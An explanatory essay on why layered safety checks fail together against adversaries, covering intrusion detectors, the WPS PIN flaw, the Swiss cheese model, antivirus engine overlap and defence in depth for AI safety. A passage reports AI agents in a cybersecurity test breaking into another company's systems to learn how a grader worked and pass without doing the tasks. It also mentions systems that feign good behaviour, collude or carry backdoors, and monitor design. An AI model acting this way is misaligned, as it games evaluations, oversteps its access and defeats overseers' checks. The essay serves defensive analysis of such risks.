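The adversary gains nothing by choosing the errors if the second check is strong where the first is weak. In the earlier example, the first check and the tailored check together miss 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.55 per cent of easy errors and 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.55 per cent of hard ones. Both possible second checks miss 10 per cent of errors on average, but when the adversary chooses the errors, the pair with the tailored check misses 0.55 per cent and the other pair misses 30.25 per cent.

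This assumes that all the errors labelled "easy" are about equally easy. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the problem for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. They recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack, since published tests often give only an average. If at least one of two detectors is equally likely to miss every attack in a category, multiplying their miss rates for that category gives the chance that both miss.

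An attacker can also choose within a category, so the categories have to be narrow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest dividing them by circumstances as well, such as whether the network is busy, because an attacker who knows that a detector misses more in heavy traffic can wait for it. They accept that nobody can know the miss probability for every possible attack in full detail.

### Lapses and blind spots

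A check may miss an error because of a *lapse*, meaning it usually catches that error, or a *blind spot*, meaning it will miss that error again. An overall miss rate does not distinguish the two.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, separated them by showing people the same pictures twice. The task was to decide whether there was a letter T among many Ls, and people routinely miss 5 to 10 per cent of the Ts in such tasks. Let P1 be the share of Ts that a person misses the first time, P2 the share they miss the second time, and P12 the share they miss both times. If every miss is a lapse, P12 equals P1 × P2. If the person can never find certain Ts and always finds the others, P12 equals the smaller of P1 and P2. For cases in between, Li and colleagues estimate the share of Ts that the person cannot find as

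d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12).

Suppose someone misses 10 per cent of the Ts each time. If they miss 1 per cent both times, d is zero and all their misses are lapses. If they miss 5.5 per cent both times, d is about 5 per cent, so roughly half of their misses come from blind spots.

In the first experiment, 20 students each looked at 300 pictures twice, and almost all their misses were lapses. The letters were white on a plain grey background, and a computer placed them at random. Li and colleagues point out that the things people look for in mammograms and airport luggage are often harder to see. They also note that a person who tended to ignore the lower left corner would have missed Ts there both times. An adversary who knew this could put every T in that corner.

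An adversary gains nothing by choosing which error to send if a check misses errors only through lapses. If two such checks each miss any error 10 per cent of the time, independently, 1 per cent of errors get past both, whichever errors the adversary chooses. But if a check misses 10 per cent of errors because of blind spots, an adversary who knows one of those blind spots can get past it every time.

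Two checks can pass a test of independence and still give no protection against an adversary who knows a kind of error they both miss. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of error, and each check always misses 100 of them. If both miss the same ten kinds, the joint miss rate is 1 per cent, as the product rule predicts, and the covariance is zero. An adversary who knows one of those ten kinds will succeed every time. A test on accidental errors that reports only overall rates could not distinguish this pair from the pair that misses only through lapses.

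The distinction is less clear when the adversary can choose the timing as well as the error. A night guard's lapses may be more common at five in the morning than at midnight. A burglar who knows this can improve his chances by coming at five, though he still can't count on a lapse.

### Repeated attempts

An adversary who doesn't know where two checks share a blind spot can look for one, and an adversary who faces only lapses can keep trying until one occurs. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing a check, independently of the others. The probability that at least one attempt in 100 succeeds is

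1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994,

or 99.4 per cent. If there is a second, independent check with the same miss rate, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The probability that at least one in 100 succeeds is then

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ = 0.22,

or 22 per cent. The second check helps a lot, but 22 per cent is far more than the one chance in 400 that a single accidental error would have. The adversary has an even chance of success after 14 attempts against one check and after 277 against two.

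Limiting the number of attempts preserves more of the second check's benefit. With five attempts, the adversary has a 23 per cent chance of passing one check and about a 1.2 per cent chance of passing two. But the limit doesn't help if the adversary has a copy of the checks and can practise in private, as malware authors do with antivirus products.

Repeating the same attempt can help only against lapses. To find a blind spot, the adversary has to try something different each time, and each failure rules something out. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) describe an attacker who tries passwords from a list of n without repeating any. After m failures, the next guess has a 1/(n − m) chance of being right, up from 1/n for the first. Even without breaking in, the attacker could sell the list of failed guesses to someone else,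 who would then need less effort.

An adversary who finds a blind spot can also exploit it repeatedly. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it. In the example with two checks, the first success takes 400 attempts on average. The adversary can repeat it at once if it was due to a shared blind spot, but if it was due to lapses, the second success will take another 400 attempts on average.

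### What a rejected attempt reveals

Suppose a lock has two dials with 20 settings each, and only one combination opens it. A thief guesses at random and keeps no record of failures. If the thief learns only whether the lock has opened, both dials have to be right on the same try, which takes 400 tries on average. If the first dial clicks when it is right, the thief can find its setting in about 20 tries, leave it there, and find the second in about 20 more, for a total of about 40. With a third dial of the same kind, the average would be about 60 if each dial clicked when it was right, compared with 8,000 if the thief learned only whether the lock had opened. Feedback on each dial lets the thief add the numbers of tries instead of multiplying them. A thief who kept a list of failures would need about half as many tries in each case.

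This works because a correct setting stays correct. It would not work against two guards who miss people only through lapses, because knowing that the first guard looked away once would not help the thief on the next attempt. Both guards would have to lapse on the same attempt, which would take 400 attempts on average.

Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), a method of connecting devices to a home wireless network, let attackers test each half of a PIN separately. In one mode, a device can join with only the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are ten million valid PINs. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains that the router's reply to a wrong PIN let an attacker work out whether the first four digits were right. The attacker therefore needed at most 10,000 attempts to find those four digits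 and 1,000 more to find the next three, for a total of 11,000 instead of ten million. (The CERT note starts from 100 million, which includes PINs with invalid checksums.) According to The Register's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup easily unlocked by security flaw* (2011), which credits the security researcher Stefan Viehböck with demonstrating the flaw, checking the PIN in halves cut the attack to a couple of hours.

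Many routers reportedly set no limit on wrong guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told CERT Coordination Center that its products locked for five minutes after five attempts, and that trying every PIN in its own test took about 189 hours, or nearly eight days. Lockouts accounted for about 183 of those hours, since 11,000 attempts trigger 2,200 locks of five minutes each. If the router had not checked the first half of the PIN separately, the lockouts would have added up to about 19 years. Technicolor planned to keep the router locked after ten wrong PINs until its owner reset it.

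Designers of login systems face the same choice when they ask for more than one proof of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, says in *Understanding New PCI Guidance on MFA* that a good system reveals nothing about whether any proof was right until the user has submitted all of them. It adds that the proofs should be independent. For example, a digital certificate stored on a laptop may not count as a separate proof if the laptop's own login details unlock it.

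More recent guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council allows a system to confirm one proof before asking for the next, but recommends against it unless the system first checks something that changes each session, such as a one-time code. An attacker who can't supply the code can't test a password. A lucky guess at the code doesn't help in the next session, whereas an attacker who finds the first half of a WPS PIN can keep using it while guessing the rest.

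### Whether probability applies to deliberate acts

These calculations assign probabilities to the results of deliberate acts. Some security specialists object to this, since it may seem odd to treat an attack as random when attackers know what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini answer that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and that the defender is still uncertain about the attacker and about what will happen. The attacker is also uncertain about the system.

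Littlewood and Strigini compare the objection with an earlier one about software. A program with a bug fails every time it meets the same conditions, so people called its failures systematic and argued that probability did not apply. But users could not predict when those conditions would arise. Littlewood and Strigini use "probability" to mean strength of belief, which can apply to an event that will happen only once.

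They do not claim that the numbers are easy to obtain. Vandalism by large crowds may provide enough data for a forecast, but extrapolating from statistics to a single attack by a hostile government is nearly impossible. They think rough probabilities are still useful for comparing designs, because one design may be better than another over a wide range of assumptions.

A stronger objection is that the probabilities can change when the defender acts on them. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this argument against a formula promoted by the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Their paper responds to Ezell and colleagues (2010), who wrote that conditioning probability judgments on current knowledge is not fundamentally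 different for terrorism than for natural or engineered systems.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, will choose the third, so the attacks ranked most likely will not happen. If the attacker instead uses the experts' estimates to choose the attack most likely to succeed, the estimates turn out to be right because the attacker followed them, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

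Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46 per cent of type A attacks have succeeded but only 11 per cent of type B, so a defender would probably strengthen the defences against A. But the attackers had used their elite members almost entirely for A:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
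| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. If better defences against A drive the attackers to B, their success rate will roughly double. The overall figures depend more on which group chose which attack than on how strong the defences were.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. The attacker cares only about success, and so would choose B on these figures. But if the attacker can find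 out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will switch to A. The expected number of deaths then depends on what the attacker can find out:

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

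The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work and gives up if neither would. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means defending partly against both plans. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, when the attacker's probabilities are unknown.

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work for real terrorism. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their reply is fair as a criticism of the formula, but toy examples can't show how often the formula gives misleading results in practice.

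Brown and Cox still recommend using probability to model what attackers may learn and how they will then decide. In the formula for two checks, their argument applies to p(x), the mix of errors, because an adversary can change the mix in response to the checks. It doesn't rule out estimating θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the chances that each check misses a given error. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that attackers control the mix, so the two positions are compatible if nobody treats an estimate of the mix as fixed. Littlewood and colleagues had already written in 1993 that security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability engineers assume. Attackers abandon methods that have failed and invent others that neither they nor the defender had thought of at the start.

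### Measuring effort instead of time

A system with a very weak lock may go for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose measuring security by how much effort an attacker has to spend, instead of how much time passes. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. For locks and passwords, effort can simply be the number of attempts. In the earlier example, R(100) is 0.6 per cent with one check and 78 per cent with two. For the WPS PIN, R(e) reaches zero at 11,000 attempts, whereas it would have taken ten million if the router had given only a joint verdict. Gashi and colleagues used the same approach when they measured attacks on the motor controller by the number of keys tried.

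An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach in the coming year also has to estimate how much effort attackers will spend. Littlewood and colleagues prefer to estimate that effort separately, because it depends on the attackers and the setting. This keeps the most unpredictable quantity out of the measure of the system.

Effort can also describe attacks in which time matters little. For example, the chance that a bribe works depends on its size, not on how long it takes to offer. But money, hours and skill are hard to combine into one number. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists education, experience, equipment, computer time and working hours among the things effort may have to include. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995), a follow-up to the 1993 paper, describes two experiments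 on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward.

The calculations with 5 per cent assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true even where attempts are easy to count. Littlewood and colleagues expect attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed, but also to learn from failures, which would have the opposite effect. If the two effects roughly cancel out, a constant chance may be a reasonable approximation, but the researchers had no data to show whether this happens. They also left open whether unlimited effort would always produce a breach, and whether many small attacks are as dangerous as one large attack that takes the same total effort. The second question depends partly on whether the attackers share what they learn.

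## The Swiss cheese model of layered defences and the intelligent adversary

People who design layered safeguards often picture them as slices of Swiss cheese. The picture comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who wrote about accidents in nuclear plants, ships and hospitals. In his model, the slices protect people from ordinary hazards. AI researchers now also use the model for safeguards that somebody, or an AI system itself, may be trying to get past.

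### Slices and holes

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes alarms, automatic shutdowns, surgeons, pilots and written procedures as layers of defence between a hazard and its victims. The layers are like slices of Swiss cheese, each with many holes, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm because another layer stops the hazard. An accident can happen only when holes in many layers line up for a moment.

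Reason gives two causes for the holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as slips, lapses and broken rules, and their effects are usually brief. *Latent conditions* come from decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers. An unreliable alarm or a shortage of staff can go unnoticed for years until it combines with an active failure. He thinks safety work should concentrate on latent conditions, because managers can find and correct them before an accident, while nobody can foresee which slip will come next.

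*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) had already made this distinction, using a row of planes instead of slices of cheese. Reason supported it with 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which listed 387 root causes. At least 92 per cent were man-made, but only about 8 per cent began with the operators. Most of the others began in maintenance or in management decisions. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the model developed over ten years and credits John Wreathall with a direct influence on it.

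Neither of Reason's articles gives a way to calculate how often the holes line up. The size of the holes corresponds to the miss rates in the formula for two checks, but nothing in the picture corresponds to the covariance.

Reason does give grounds for expecting some holes to line up. He writes that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. A latent condition can also affect several slices. Staff cuts at a hospital, for example, may tire both the nurse who prepares a dose and the colleague who checks it. Operators sometimes remove defences themselves, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The test plan at Chernobyl required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and when the reactor became unstable they removed its remaining defences too. Reason adds that elaborate layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who control it.

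### What an adversary gains by seeing the holes

Suppose there are four slices, and each position on each slice has a 10 per cent chance of being a hole, independently of the others. A hazard that arrives at a random position gets through all four slices one time in 10,000. An adversary who can see the holes needs just one position that is open in all four. Whether such a position exists depends on how many positions there are or, for a check, how many kinds of error there are:

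| Positions on each slice | Random hazard passes four slices | A path exists through four slices | A path exists through six slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | almost 100% | 63% |

The accident rate is the same in every row, so the defender would not learn from accidents which row applies. Extra slices still help against the adversary as long as their holes are positioned independently. But a large program can go wrong in so many ways that, even if only a tiny fraction of them pass through every slice, an adversary may have plenty to choose from.

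The movement of the holes protects less than it might seem to. If four guards are each independently distracted for one hour in ten, all four will be distracted in the same hour about once every 14 months. A fault that occurs at random is very unlikely to fall in that hour, but a burglar who can watch all four guards can wait for that hour to come.

An adversary can also make holes in the layers. Reason wrote in 1990 that an isolated unsafe act in a highly protected system has a vanishingly small chance of getting through every layer, because an accident requires several causes to come together. A saboteur can bring those causes together on purpose, for example by switching off the safety systems that Chernobyl's operators switched off for a test.

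### How far the holes in security products overlap

In *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, Frei (2013) measured the overlap in missed attacks among 37 security products from 24 vendors. His employer, the testing company NSS Labs, took no money from vendors for the study. Some of the products were firewalls or intrusion prevention systems, which block attacks arriving over a network. The rest were endpoint protection products, such as antivirus software, which run on individual computers.

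NSS engineers attacked the network products with up to 1,711 exploits, pieces of software or data that take advantage of a flaw in a program. They used only 43 for the endpoint products. For each of 606 pairs of products, Frei compared the share of exploits that both missed with the share that the product rule predicted. These are some of the averages:

| Products in the pair | Average miss rate | Both miss, predicted | Both miss, measured |
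|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoint products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% |
| Two intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
| Two firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Two firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
| One intrusion prevention system and one firewall, 2012 | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% |

The product rule gave too low a figure for 554 of the 606 pairs, by a factor of about six on average. The error was more than tenfold for only 58 pairs, and 87-fold for the worst. Only a minority of pairs therefore fit the claim in an NSS Labs press release that ignoring the correlation leads people to overestimate the benefit of layers "by orders of magnitude".

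A second product still helped. Among the 2013 firewalls, a second one stopped on average about 78 per cent of the exploits that the first missed, compared with the 96 per cent expected if their failures were independent. For endpoint products, the figures were 43 and 55 per cent.

Combining two types of product did not remove the overlap. An intrusion prevention system and a firewall jointly missed about twice as many exploits as predicted, a worse ratio than for two firewalls in the same year. Frei argues that this is because most vendors get their information about threats and vulnerabilities from the same sources. The study did not test this explanation, but it resembles the case of the reactor programs, which separate teams wrote from the same faulty specification.

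Only 19 pairs blocked every exploit. Frei told eWEEK that layered security performs well with the right combinations. NSS stood to gain from that conclusion, since the press release advised companies to choose products by comparing their results in NSS's tests.

NSS chose which exploits to test, so the percentages describe its sample and not what an attacker would send. In the 2013 test, eight exploits got past all nine firewalls. If the firewalls had failed independently at their average rate, less than one exploit in a trillion would have done so. The eight were about 0.5 per cent of the exploits tested, but an attacker with any one of them could have beaten all nine firewalls at once. NSS did not use exploits for previously undisclosed flaws, and an attacker with one of those would probably do better still.

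### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, which they think is a deeper fault than its lack of a correlation. For this reason, they count it among the older models that safety science has moved beyond. They draw on Nancy Leveson, who earlier tested N-version programming with Knight. In her approach, safety is a property of a whole system, including the organisation that runs it, and accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification.

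One of their cases is a model that US healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Black patients spent far less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. A second check on whether the model predicted costs accurately could also have passed it. More slices would not have helped if they all tested the system against the same mistaken goal.

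The criticism that the model assumes random failure is only partly fair to Reason. In 1990 he gave chance a large part in causing accidents, but in 2000 he wrote that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns. The criticism applies better to people who use the picture to justify multiplying probabilities.

Kroll and colleagues also criticise that practice, saying that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities, sometimes taken from a component's manufacturer, and then ignore the risk. A related mistake is to carry evidence from one setting to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The new version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and several fatal accidents followed.

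Their approach still does not account for an adversary, since they recommend assuming that the people who operate and manage a system are acting in good faith. But their preference for removing points of hazard from the design also helps against attackers, who can't use a route that doesn't exist.

The Swiss cheese picture can be useful without any numbers. A contributor to KevinMD (2012), a medical website, called it the fundamental mental model of patient safety, as central to that field as the double helix is to genetics. The contributor compared reading Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, to putting on glasses for the first time. Someone who learns from the picture to look for missing protection, instead of someone to blame, has learned something true whether or not the holes are correlated. Reason himself said in 1990 that his related comparison of latent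 failures to germs in the body was "far from being a workable theory". The picture can be valuable for teaching without showing that a particular set of layers makes harm unlikely.

### Defence in depth for AI

Engineers use the term *defence in depth* for combining several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. Dung and Mai (2025) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind appealed to this idea when discussing misuse in its 2025 account of technical AI safety, and that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, has argued that such research is best seen as one layer among many.

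Dung and Mai agree with the general idea because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. They also note that people can still get around language models' safeguards despite developers' massive efforts.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use that year's incidents to argue for defence in depth. In July, OpenAI reported that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents had found a way to work out the right answers without doing the tasks, and believed that an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only the answers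 and did not inspect the activity records. The agents were trying to find out about the next slice of defence, which hazards in Reason's model do not do.

Lu and Bengio recommend controls that are "heterogeneous and partially independent". This is more careful than claiming full independence, but they do not estimate how independent the controls would be. They also suggest sending copies of an agent's actions to a separate monitor through a one-way channel. The monitor would not question the agent or write anything where the agent could read it, so the agent would have less chance to learn what the monitor looks for.

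Few published estimates of AI risk address the correlation between safeguards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked which techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven:

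- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system to produce outputs that people rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI system that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a capable system on the judgments of a less capable supervisor.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
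- *Representation engineering* finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems to match the combined result.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai define a *failure mode* as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They judged each technique against seven such conditions, and summarised the results in a table. Their written explanations disagree with that table in three places:

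| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it in their table | Added by their written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear | None |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear | Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
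| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear | Iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes, and the last two also share a sixth. All three fit easily into how companies already train language models, so the layers that are easiest to combine also share the most failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

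The disagreements affect one of their conclusions, that Scientist AI and iterated amplification are promising because these have the fewest failure modes. The table lists two for iterated amplification, but their explanation lists four, twice as many as for representation engineering. The case for Scientist AI is weakened less, since the explanation raises its total only from one to two, with collusion still unclear.

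Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode does not tell us how often they fail together. Suppose a condition arises in 10 per cent of AI systems, and two techniques each fail in a fifth of those systems and in no others. Each technique then fails 2 per cent of the time, and the product rule predicts that both fail 0.04 per cent of the time. If they fail in exactly the same systems, the true figure is 2 per cent. If they fail independently whenever the condition arises, it is 0.4 per cent, and if they never fail in the same system, it is zero. The entries in Dung and Mai's table would be the same in all three cases. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their list of failure modes incomplete, so two techniques that share none of the seven listed could still share another.

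The seven conditions may not be separate, either. A system that feigns good behaviour could exploit other weaknesses in the table, for example by misbehaving only on work that is hard to judge. Whether that work gets past several techniques would depend partly on what the system knew about them.

The closest the paper comes to a measured joint failure is an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They studied a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training could fail to remove the backdoor even when used together.

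Dung and Mai compared seven techniques, all of which shape a system during training or alter its internal workings. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they expect to be promising additional layers because they differ so much from those seven. That is reasonable, but Frei's firewalls and intrusion prevention systems were also different types of product, and they still tended to miss the same exploits.

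## Multi-engine malware scanning and the services built to defeat it

Antivirus scanning is a larger test of redundancy than Frei's exploits were, and it uses malware caught in the wild. The website VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through many companies' antivirus engines and reports each engine's verdict. Most of these engines compare the file with *signatures*, patterns taken from known malware. Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, counted 53 engines on the site.

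Separate companies build the engines, and all of them receive the same file. VirusTotal reports each engine's verdict separately, so researchers can later work out what any combination of engines would have caught. If one alarm is enough to block a file, the file has to pass every engine in the combination.

The engines aren't fully independent, though. VirusTotal shares uploaded files with the antivirus companies, so the other engines may soon have a signature for a file that only one recognises today. This improves detection, but it also gives the companies a common source of information. Frei suspected that a common source made firewalls miss the same exploits.

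*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes CloudAV, an early system built on the same idea, which Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian published in 2008 under the name "N-version antivirus". Each computer on a network sent suspicious files to a central service that ran several engines, then kept its own record of the verdicts. During a six-month trial on a university network, the computers could decide from these records in more than 99 per cent of cases, so the extra engines slowed them down very little.

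### Pairs and larger sets of engines

*An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009), by researchers at City University London and their partners, measured how much a second engine adds. The study used 1,599 malware samples collected over 178 days in 2008 by honeypots, decoy computers that appear vulnerable and keep whatever attackers send them. VirusTotal checked each sample with up to 32 engines, every day for at least 30 days. The miss rates below count sample-days, meaning one sample on one day.

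The best engine missed 0.027 per cent of sample-days, equivalent to missing a single sample on about 13 days. The six worst missed between 23 and 98 per cent. Of the 496 possible pairs of engines, 91 caught every sample on every day, and 163 did better than the best single engine.

In some pairs the second engine added nothing, because it missed everything the first one missed. Pairing two weak engines helped little. Of the 15 pairs made from the six worst engines, 14 still missed more than 10 per cent.

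Engines sometimes got worse over time. One failed to detect 586 samples that it had detected earlier. Gashi and colleagues suggest that companies may have deleted signatures that were causing false alarms. An update can therefore make an engine miss malware it used to catch.

Bishop and colleagues dropped the six worst engines, which they thought no administrator would choose, and looked at sets of two or more of the other 26. Eighty of the 325 pairs caught every sample, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 sets of three. Every set of 15 did so, because no sample got past more than 14 engines on the same day.

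Fourteen of the 26 engines missed the same sample, which is strong evidence that they did not fail independently. Every engine missed fewer than 10 per cent of samples. Even if each had missed 10 per cent, the chance of independent engines producing a single such case in the whole study would have been at most about 1 in 700.

The study's 1,599 samples were also less varied than their number suggests. Much malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so one program can turn up as many different files. Gashi and colleagues found that 1,054 of the samples had arrived only once and belonged to 81 families. An engine may therefore catch or miss hundreds of these samples together, depending on whether it recognises a single family.

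### A file that 31 engines missed

Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the test in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, using 922 samples that honeypots collected over 23 days in August 2012. They started with 42 engines and analysed combinations of the best 35. Diversity helped again, but less than before. Fewer than 12 per cent of pairs and fewer than 24 per cent of sets of three caught everything.

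According to the miss rates that Cukier and colleagues list, the 35 engines each missed an average of only 0.3 per cent of about 20,000 sample-days. If the engines had failed independently, two average engines would be expected to share about 0.2 misses in the whole study, and at the listed rates more than 80 per cent of pairs would have caught everything.

A single file could account for most of the difference. At least one sample got past 31 of the 35 engines on the same day, and that alone was enough to defeat 465 of the 595 possible pairs:

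| Engines in the set | Sets that caught everything, 2008 | Sets that caught everything, 2012 | Sets that a file missed by 31 engines gets past, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | under 12% | 78% |
| 3 | 52% | under 24% | 69% |
| 6 | 94% | over 50% | 45% |
| 15 | 100% | about 90% | 9% |

For sets of six and 15, the last two columns add up to nearly 100 per cent, so almost all the failures of these sets could have come from that one file or from others that the same engines missed.

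An ordinary user would rarely encounter such a file, and most pairs would protect that user very well. But an attacker who sent only that file would get past more than three quarters of the pairs. Ruling this out took 15 engines for the 2008 samples and 32 for the 2012 samples.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, report simulations suggesting that differences in the engines' miss rates affected the results more than dependence between the engines did. They add that dependence might matter more for the rare cases that large sets of engines all miss, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

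### False alarms and borrowed verdicts

The City University studies used only malware, so they could not measure how often the engines wrongly flag harmless files. If any one engine can block a file, each additional engine can only add to these false alarms. Suppose each engine wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000, independently of the others. A company that receives 10,000 new harmless files a month would get about ten false alarms with one engine and about 70 with seven.

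The company could require two engines to agree before it blocks a file, but it would then miss more malware. In the 2008 data, 1,353 sets of three engines caught everything when one alarm was enough, but only 119 did when two of the three had to agree. An attacker would also have less to do, needing to evade only two of the three engines.

From the same data, Bishop and colleagues derived a rough rule that for each extra engine that has to agree, a set needs two more engines to keep the same chance of missing nothing. Requiring a majority reduced detection especially sharply, with no more than about 5 per cent of sets of any size catching everything. The reduction was much smaller in 2012, when over 34 per cent of sets of 27 or 29 engines caught everything by majority vote. The amount of detection lost in avoiding false alarms evidently depends on the malware too.

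Agreement between engines also means less if one company copies another's verdicts. If engine B flags a file only after engine A has, B adds no protection against new malware. It also repeats A's false alarms, so requiring two engines to agree no longer filters them out. Relying on a few well-known engines doesn't remove the need to test them. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues) reports that Zhu and colleagues (2020) collected daily VirusTotal results for about 14,000 files and found that even engines considered trustworthy could perform poorly and inconsistently.

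### Three to seven scanners

Haq and colleagues themselves studied a much larger collection, 635,478 samples that members of the security community submitted to the sharing site MalwareBazaar between 2020 and 2023. For a third of these samples, fewer than 60 per cent of the engines detected the malware. Some malware families were much harder to detect than others. On average, 72 per cent of engines detected a sample of Emotet, the most common family, but only 39 per cent detected a sample of sLoad, which was also common.

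The median engine missed 28 per cent of samples from the 20 most common families. In the 2012 honeypot study, the median engine missed about 0.24 per cent. The engines and years differed, and some of the later misses may be files of a type the engine does not scan. Even so, neither figure is a safe estimate of the miss rate for malware from another source.

To find out how many engines are worth having, Haq and colleagues ran repeated simulations in which they added up to 20 randomly chosen engines one by one and counted a sample as caught if any engine detected it. The gains began to level off at five to seven engines. On a smaller set of 1,500 recent samples, they levelled off at three to five. Haq and colleagues therefore call three to seven engines optimal and advise against more because the extra detection no longer justifies the cost.

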